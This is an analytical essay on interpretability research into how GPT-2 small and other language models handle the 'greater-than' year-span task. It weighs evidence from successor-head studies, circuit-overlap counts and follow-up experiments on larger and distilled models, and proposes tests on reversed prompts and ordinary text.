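The score used in the counting study can't distinguish decopying from succession. If the last number was 5, lowering the logit of 5 improves the score as much as raising the logit of 6. An MLP 9 that only decopied could therefore account for most of the score. It would also help on year-span prompts, where the heads raise YY, a wrong answer. With years, MLP 9 must do more than decopy, since its output raises all the years above YY. But decopying, which is neither counting nor comparing, may be what the two tasks share.

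### A greater-than bias in the weights of a successor head

*Successor Heads* examines head 12.0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, a language model roughly ten times the size of GPT-2 small. For the words from "first" to "tenth", the head's weights favour the next word most, but they also favour words further ahead over words further back. Given "third", for example, the weights should favour "sixth" over "first". The researchers call this a greater-than bias.

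The bias depends only on the token and the model's weights, so it can't come from an expectation about how long wars last, or from words such as "lasted". If 9.1 has the same bias, it would push towards later years whenever it attends to YY, even on reversed prompts, which call for earlier years.

The researchers decomposed the vectors the head reads to try to explain how it steps forward, and found ten "mod-10" features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February" and "twelve". When this feature passes through the head, it raises the logits of numbers that end in 3. Goodfire's feature for start years ending in 1, which raises the logits of end years ending in 2, seems related to these.

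But the mod-10 features have no greater-than bias of their own. When the researchers subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for 35 and added the feature for 3, the head gave a high logit to 43, not 33. A final-digit feature can't distinguish the thirties from the forties, and the head's greater-than bias favoured the later number. For numbers in the twenties, the same jump of ten happened in two-thirds of the edits that should have lowered the final digit. The researchers conclude that successor heads must also use other numerical information, which they didn't identify.

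A successor head with this bias already does part of what greater-than requires, because it ranks later items above earlier ones. The two descriptions differ in how far ahead the preference extends and how quickly it fades. A series of ten words can't establish either for a century of years, and the study doesn't measure the bias in GPT-2 small. The closest evidence for that model is that head 9.1 gave 79, 80 and 81 for 78, and that Lan and colleagues describe it as often outputting the next number "or higher".

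### Successor-head behaviour in ordinary text

To see what the Pythia head does outside test prompts, the researchers behind *Successor Heads* took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. At each position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They then sorted the cases where the head had helped:

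- Successor: the correct token follows one of the five tokens to which the head attends most.
- Greater-than: the correct token is further along a series than one of those five, but isn't a direct successor. An example is "third" when the head attends to "first".
- Acronym: the correct token is an abbreviation whose last letter begins the word to which the head attends most, as with "OSD" and "Defense".
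- Copying: the correct token has already occurred and is one of the five.

Successor cases accounted for 38.2% of the head's total benefit. Greater-than, acronym and copying cases together accounted for about 33%, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of these four categories. The paper also repeats the measurement for the head's indirect effect, which passes through later components, and its total effect, which includes both direct and indirect effects. It replaces the head's output with either its average output or its output on another passage.

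| Effect measured | Replacement | Successor | Greater-than | Acronym | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Another passage | 33% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Indirect | Average | 6.5% | 12% | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| Indirect | Another passage | 5.8% | 11% | 2.7% | 8% |
| Total | Average | 27% | 10% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| Total | Another passage | 30% | 11% | 6.5% | 6.2% |

The greater-than share stays between 10% and 12% throughout, while the successor share falls to about 6% for the indirect effect. This difference could matter for predicting years, because head 9.1 acts partly through MLP 9. But the percentages in each row are shares of a different total, so 12% of the indirect benefit may be small.

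The greater-than category is also rather easy to satisfy. If the head attends to 3 and 7 and the next token is 5, the case counts, because 5 is greater than 3. The study has no matching category for earlier items, so it can't show whether the head ever helps the model predict one. Most such cases would be among those that fit none of the four categories.

In all 64 passages where the next token was the next label in a list, such as a footnote number, the same head contributed more to the correct answer than any other head. Such text is common, so learning to step forward helps a model predict its training data, while learning to step backward helps very little.

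### How much the shared components prove

A component can take part in two tasks without doing the same thing in both. For example, the Pythia head completes both series and acronyms, and completing an acronym such as "OSD" is not counting.

The circuits also overlap less than the prominence of 9.1 suggests. Lan and colleagues list 14 heads in their numerals circuit, and only two, 8.8 and 9.1, are among the seven heads in the year-span circuit. Seven heads picked at random would include at least two of those 14 about 14% of the time. The circuits for months and number words each add one more shared head, 7.10 and 8.11.

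The same paper lists 26 heads for the task of choosing between two names, and two of them, 5.5 and 6.9, are also in the year-span circuit. The year-span circuit therefore shares as many heads with the naming circuit as with the counting circuit. If the original paper's captions are right about the year-span circuit's heads and its text is wrong, both overlaps rise to three. The naming circuit is larger, so it would overlap more by chance, and a simple count ignores how much each head matters. Even so, the number of shared heads is poor evidence for a successor mechanism.

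Lan and colleagues also looked at the greater-than task and decreasing sequences. They found a few overlaps with their counting circuits but more differences, and left those tasks out of the main study. Unfortunately, they give no figures for this comparison, the most direct anyone has made in GPT-2 small. They also found that shared heads don't make circuits interchangeable. All but one of the heads in the numerals circuit are in the number-word circuit, yet the numerals circuit achieves only 48% of the full model's score on number words.

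Tigges and colleagues (2024), who include Hanna from the original study, say in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that successor heads support greater-than behaviour in Pythia models. The heads appear at about the same point in training as the ability. Later in training, successor behaviour in the circuits declines, but performance on the year task does not. Tigges and colleagues point out that fewer heads could sustain performance if each had a larger effect. The timing fits a contribution from successor heads, but it doesn't show that the models choose later years by counting.

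Cutoff sharpness has already ruled out an exact successor on year-span prompts. GPT-2 small often answers YY+1 on lists of years with a fixed step, as a successor head would, but Hanna and colleagues report that the model uses other components for those lists. If they are right, head 9.1 doesn't produce GPT-2 small's most successor-like answers about years.

Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, seems to treat such lists differently. When Lan and colleagues removed the heads of its counting circuit, it failed on at least 96% of lists with steps of 2, 3, 10 or 100. Removing 100 other heads at random made it fail on no more than 28%. But the counting circuits contain 80 to 90 heads each, and removing them also made the model fail on at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions, so the model uses these heads for much more than counting.

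### Whether head 9.1 signals YY or the years after it

Hanna and colleagues interpret the heads in their circuit as signalling YY to the MLPs, whereas a successor head would raise YY+1. The two readings seem to conflict, but the paper plots output only for heads 7.11 and 8.10, so it doesn't show what 9.1 writes. In the appendix, they also leave 9.1's inputs untraced, reasoning that the heads work together and have a different role from the MLPs.

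Head 9.1 seems to be an exception. The other six heads feed MLP 8, while 9.1 feeds MLP 9 and has the largest direct effect on the output of any head. A pure YY signal would not explain this effect well, because YY is itself a wrong answer. If 9.1 only raised 32, patching it with the 1701 sentence would make it raise 01 instead, which is also wrong, so the score should fall very little, if at all. If it raised 33, 34 and 35, patching would make it raise 02, 03 and 04 instead, and the score would drop, as expected for a component that helps with the task.

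The next-day study supports a mixed arrangement. Gould and colleagues found that heads 6.9 and 7.10, both in the year-span circuit, copy the day they are given. When their outputs were read through the logit lens, that day had average probabilities of 0.81 and 0.41, respectively. If the heads process years as they process days, most of them pass on 32, as Hanna and colleagues propose, while 9.1 passes on 33 and a few later numbers. Its copy score suggests it often passes on 32 too.

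The MLPs could use either signal, since a spike at 33 identifies the start year as well as a spike at 32 if the MLPs have learned to read it that way. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* found that 9.1 carries the start year to MLP 10 by tracing MLP 10's features back through the head to early features that respond to two-digit numbers. The link appeared even in a measure based only on the model's weights, which surprised the researchers because only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. This shows which tokens 9.1 reads for MLP 10, but not whether the head copies the start year or outputs its successor, since it would read YY in either case.

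*Beyond Components* (2025) breaks down the matrix that determines where a head attends on the year task. A single direction mostly determines where head 6.9 attends, while several directions do so for head 9.1. The two heads therefore find their targets differently. Because the paper studies attention rather than output, it also leaves the question open.

In a logit-lens grid for head 9.1, a line at YY would confirm the original reading, a line one place to the right would mean the head is an exact successor, and a band that fades over a decade or two would mean it is a broad one. Patching the head's direct route would then show how much this affects the final answer. If 9.1 directly promotes the years soon after YY, patching that route should lower the probability of 1735 much more than that of 1770 for a war that began in 1732. If it only signals the start year, patching should change neither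 probability much.

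## What tests on other models and prompts can show

Researchers have reused the year task many times since 2023, mostly to test methods for finding circuits or to see whether a circuit found in one model also appears in another. Most of these studies can't show whether the mechanism compares years or just moves forward from the last year in the prompt, because that would require either some prompts where moving forward is wrong or a score that depends on how far forward the model goes.

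### Scoring that rewards any later year

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested the original war sentence on three larger models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B (which uses only about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token). The test used 500 prompts and counted any two-digit number above the start year as correct. Correct years outscored incorrect ones 97 to 98% of the time in every model, and the most likely next token was a later year on 99.6% of prompts.

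These scores are weaker evidence than they seem that language models learn greater-than. As with the original score, a model could score just as well by computing a broad successor or an exact successor, or by always answering "99".

Xu's interventions are more informative. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attend most selectively from the end of the sentence to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages over many prompts. Xu separately did the same to heads that mainly attend to the previous token. Xu also had the models continue series of days, months and numbers, and listed five candidate heads for that task.

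| Model | Fall in later-year top guesses, year heads replaced | Fall, previous-token heads replaced | Year heads also on the series list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 68.6 points | 0 | 2 of 5 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.6 points | 0.2 points | 0 of 5 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.6 points | 6.0 points | 1 of 5 |

The first row rules out the possibility that Pythia 1B answers "99" whatever the start year, since replacing five random heads from the same layers had no effect. The model needs information about the start year, but that would be true under every description of the mechanism except a late-year preference.

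I think the overlap in the last column is only weak evidence for succession, even in Pythia 1B, where the two lists of five heads share two. Two random lists of five from the model's 128 heads would share two or more only about 1% of the time, but Xu chose the heads by where they attend rather than what they write. One of the shared heads is an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, and the other mostly attends to the first token.

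In OLMo 1B, replacing the year heads barely changed the top guess but cut the gap between the average logits of later and earlier years by 1.98, from about 5.0. Xu concludes that the method for finding circuits carries over between models but the circuits themselves do not. If so, even a decisive result in one of these models wouldn't establish what GPT-2 small does.

Tigges and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using the original sentence and the probability difference. All but the smallest model had about the same score at the end of training. The larger models could help test Hanna and colleagues' guess that GPT-2 small had no capacity to spare for earlier years, but only with prompts that call for an earlier year. Year-span prompts never do, so a model's score would be the same whether or not it could handle earlier years.

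### A greater-than test that rewards the next year

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) scores the task differently. Its method runs a circuit search on many random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the connections that nearly always turn up. One test applies it to GPT-2 small on a task called Greater-Than. In the printed example, a war lasted "from the year 1799 to the year", the correct answer is 1800, and the wrong alternative is 1840.

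Both years are later than 1799, but the task counts a model as correct only if its top prediction is exactly 1800. The task therefore tests succession, since an exact successor mechanism would always pass and a fixed greater-than mechanism that treated all later years alike would nearly always fail.

GPT-2 small scored 100% on the prompts that Anani and colleagues used, and so did a certified circuit with about 1% of the model's connections, whereas the ordinary search needed 4%. The choice of years is a likelier explanation for these scores than GPT-2 small predicting end years by adding one, which its low cutoff sharpness rules out on year-span prompts. The other example that Anani and colleagues print starts in 1399 and has 1400 as its answer, so both printed answers are round centuries. If the remaining prompts are similar, a tendency to predict round years would be enough to explain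 the scores.

The prompts also end before the century digits, so the model must supply a whole year instead of only its last two digits. Hanna and colleagues left out start years at the very end of a century. The small certified circuit may therefore be largely unrelated to the year-span circuit, even though both come from the same model and have the same name.

### Yes-or-no comparisons

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) replaced the war sentence with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and compared the logits of "Yes" and "No". They wanted a circuit that was more algorithmic and less like induction. The model can't produce a yes or a no by moving forward from the last number, so this prompt avoids the main problem with the year task. It also includes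 both numbers, which answers the objection that a comparison needs two.

The six models in the study, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, were right on at least 98% of 1,000 prompts. If the numbers were drawn evenly from 1000 to 9999, there would be 81 million ordered pairs, far too many to memorize one by one. Comparing only the first digits, and guessing when they match, would be right about 94% of the time. So these models seem to compare numbers, and to use more than the first digit.

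Bhardia and colleagues swap the two numbers, so the correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no, but they always use the sign ">". A mechanism that answered yes whenever the first number was larger, regardless of the sign, would therefore answer every prompt correctly. Adding prompts such as "Is 1923 < 1987?" would show whether the model's answer depends on the relation, much as swapping "started" and "ended" would on the year task.

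The results from inside the models varied by model family. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of head 24.5 from a prompt whose answer was yes into one whose answer was no restored 37% of the difference between the two prompts. Copying the output of head 24.7 restored 20%, and no other single head restored more than about 7%. The same two heads had the largest effects for two-digit and eight-digit numbers. Pushing either head's output along a single direction moved the answer steadily towards yes or no. The other three Qwen models also had one or two heads that stood out.

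In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the answer was already visible before the layer of the strongest head, and in Gemma that head restored only 8%. Bhardia and colleagues take this as evidence that similar accuracy doesn't imply a similar mechanism. (They looked for the answer only along the two directions in which the vectors vary most, so the Qwen models might also hold it earlier in a less prominent form.)

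None of this transfers easily to GPT-2 small, which already fails at the explicit comparison in "1732 is smaller than 17". Bhardia and colleagues show that there is a better prompt for models that can answer it, but results from those models shouldn't count as evidence that the year-span circuit compares years.

### What a six-layer copy of GPT-2 keeps

DistilGPT-2 has half as many layers as GPT-2 small. Its developers trained it to match GPT-2 small's output probabilities, a method called distillation. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that DistilGPT-2 keeps 87.7% of GPT-2 small's performance on the year task, although it has no layers 6 to 11.

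That percentage is the ratio of two average probabilities for later years, 0.750 for the student and 0.855 for the teacher. This score has the same weakness as the others, perhaps to a greater degree, because a model that ignored the start year and always spread its probability evenly over 50 to 99 would average about 0.75 over start years from 02 to 98. But DistilGPT-2 does seem to use the start year, since restoring head 0.1's normal output in a corrupted prompt raised the probability of later years by 0.28.

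Faumi and Sumanathilaka call the result active remapping. The largest contributions come from layer 9 in the teacher, including head 9.1, and from layer 4 in the student, including head 4.1. The attention patterns of these two heads have an average correlation of 0.945.

A simpler explanation for the matching head numbers may be that DistilGPT-2 kept head 9.1 from its teacher and didn't relearn it. It began training with weights copied from every other layer of the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't say which layers, but if they were the odd-numbered ones, layer 9 became layer 4 and head 4.1 started as an exact copy of head 9.1. Describing DistilGPT-2 as "without the circuit's late heads" would then be misleading, because although it has no layer 9, its layer 4 would have started with that layer's weights.

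Either way, the result shows that the behaviour doesn't need all of GPT-2 small's depth, but not what the mechanism computes. A student that imitates its teacher's probabilities should learn a tendency to favour later years as readily as a comparison. The correlation also concerns only where the two heads attend, so they could be passing on either YY or the years after it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say they have not verified the full causal chain from the start year to the output.

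Testing the student model on reversed prompts would be more useful. If it also completed "ended in 1732 and started in 17" with later years, it would be making the same mistake as GPT-2 with half the layers, and researchers could look for the cause in the smaller model.

### How the start year's effect reverses during training

Dahiya and Blondin followed the year task through the training of three Pythia models. In an early band of layers, they replaced the model's internal state at the YY token with the state from a sentence with a different start year, then measured the change in the probability difference.

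| Model | Change after 1,000 training steps | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| Pythia 410M | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| Pythia 1B | +0.319 | −0.733 |

Early in training, the models did better with the wrong start year than with the right one. Copying would explain this, because a model that has learned only to repeat recent tokens will tend to answer 23 for a war that began in 1723, which counts as wrong. If the prompt gives a different year, the model will tend to copy that year's last two digits, which are often above 23 and so count as correct.

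But copying is only a guess here. Dahiya and Blondin traced copying to particular heads in the task of choosing between two names, and they say they have not established the same mechanism for years. They ran a random-vector control on names but report none for years, so any disruption of the state might produce the early gain.

The large falls at the end of training show that the mature models rely on the start year. The size of the falls may also be evidence about the mechanism. Suppose the replacement years are spread evenly from 02 to 98 and the model treats them as real. The score of a perfect fixed greater-than would then fall by about 0.50, because the years above the replacement year are often above the true one too. The score of a broad successor with a 16-year window would fall by about 0.85. The measured falls are all larger than 0.50, which fits the broad successor better, or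 at least an output that fades after a couple of decades, as GPT-2 small's does. This is tentative, because Dahiya and Blondin don't say how they chose the replacement years, and a bias towards early ones would make the falls larger under both descriptions.

The reversal suggests that in GPT-2 small, the heads that raise YY may have developed before the MLPs that raise later years. If so, the start year would have hurt the model's predictions until the MLPs learned to use it. The finished model can't confirm this, but Dahiya and Blondin used saved checkpoints from two independently trained GPT-2 small models for their naming experiments, and the year task could be run on those too.

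### Tests of direction in larger models

None of these studies tests a model on the reversed prompt, so they don't show whether larger models make GPT-2 small's mistake. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) comes closest to testing both directions, but it uses word problems instead of years. Each of its 300 scenarios describes amounts of time, money or activity for two people, and the model must classify the second person's total as more than, less than or equal to the first's.

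Shafiei and colleagues measured errors separately for each answer. For "more", they measured how often the model gave that answer on problems where it was wrong. With neutral wording, most of the six models erred mainly toward "more". The rate of wrong "more" answers ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for Qwen2.5-3B. Adding "less" to the prompt raised the rate of wrong "less" answers, so wording could reverse the direction of the errors.

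A default towards "more" is somewhat like a default towards later years, but choosing a word to describe two totals is a different task from continuing a date, and nobody has linked the two to a shared mechanism. Shafiei and colleagues also collected the answers in May 2025, so the models' error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

The scoring method is still worth borrowing. On a set of year prompts, half calling for a later year and half for an earlier one, researchers could separately report how often a model picks a later year when it should pick an earlier one, and how often it picks an earlier year when it should pick a later one. A model that always favored later years would have an error rate close to 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. A model that compared years correctly would have low rates on both, and one that was unreliable in both directions would have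 higher but similar rates. Averaging the two rates would hide the difference between the model that always favored later years and the unreliable one, because both could average 50%.

### The missing test on ordinary text

Every prompt in the original study came from a template, and so did nearly all of the later ones. The tests therefore don't show what the circuit does in text that wasn't written to activate it, which is the critic's strongest demand.

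The 2023 study *Copy Suppression* is a good template for such a test. It replaced a label tied to names in one kind of sentence with a description that applies to any text. A description like this can be tested on text far outside the original task, so it can turn out to be wrong.

Tests on other models can also distinguish what a head does from whether it helps the model do the task. Tigges and colleagues report that copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small on the naming task because they suppress the correct name, but help Pythia models because they suppress the wrong one. A year-span circuit would be similar if it made later years more likely whether or not they were right.

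For the year-span circuit, the test could go like this:

1. Collect passages of ordinary text in which one year follows another from the same century, whichever of the two is later.
2. At the point where the second year's last two digits are due, replace the signal that the circuit's heads send to the late MLPs with the signal for a different first year. Record which next tokens gain and lose probability.
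3. Sort the cases by whether the true second year is later, earlier or the same, and by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat the replacement after other numbers, such as prices, page numbers and scores, and at places where no number is due.

Replacing the signal is better than removing the MLPs, because the MLPs presumably have many other functions in ordinary text. This makes a circuit with four MLPs harder to study than an attention head.

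The third step needs text that mentions later years before earlier ones, which is fairly common. CVs and publication lists often put the newest entry first, and biographies go back to explain someone's childhood. If the circuit made later years more likely in these passages too, the result on reversed prompts would extend to ordinary writing. The case against a two-way comparison would weaken considerably if the circuit made earlier years more likely in even one kind of passage.

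Testing different gaps between the two years would help to separate a fixed greater-than from a broad successor, because only a fixed greater-than should still help when the years are 60 years apart. Sentences about wars bring in expectations about how long wars last, but ordinary text also has years that are far apart for other reasons, such as the years of an author's birth and a modern reprint.

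The fourth step bears most directly on the circuit's name, because it could show the circuit doing something other than comparing or counting. The study of Pythia's successor head on ordinary text found that succession accounted for well under half of that head's benefit. If raising later numbers were a similarly small share of what the year-span circuit does, both "greater-than" and "successor" would describe only part of its function.
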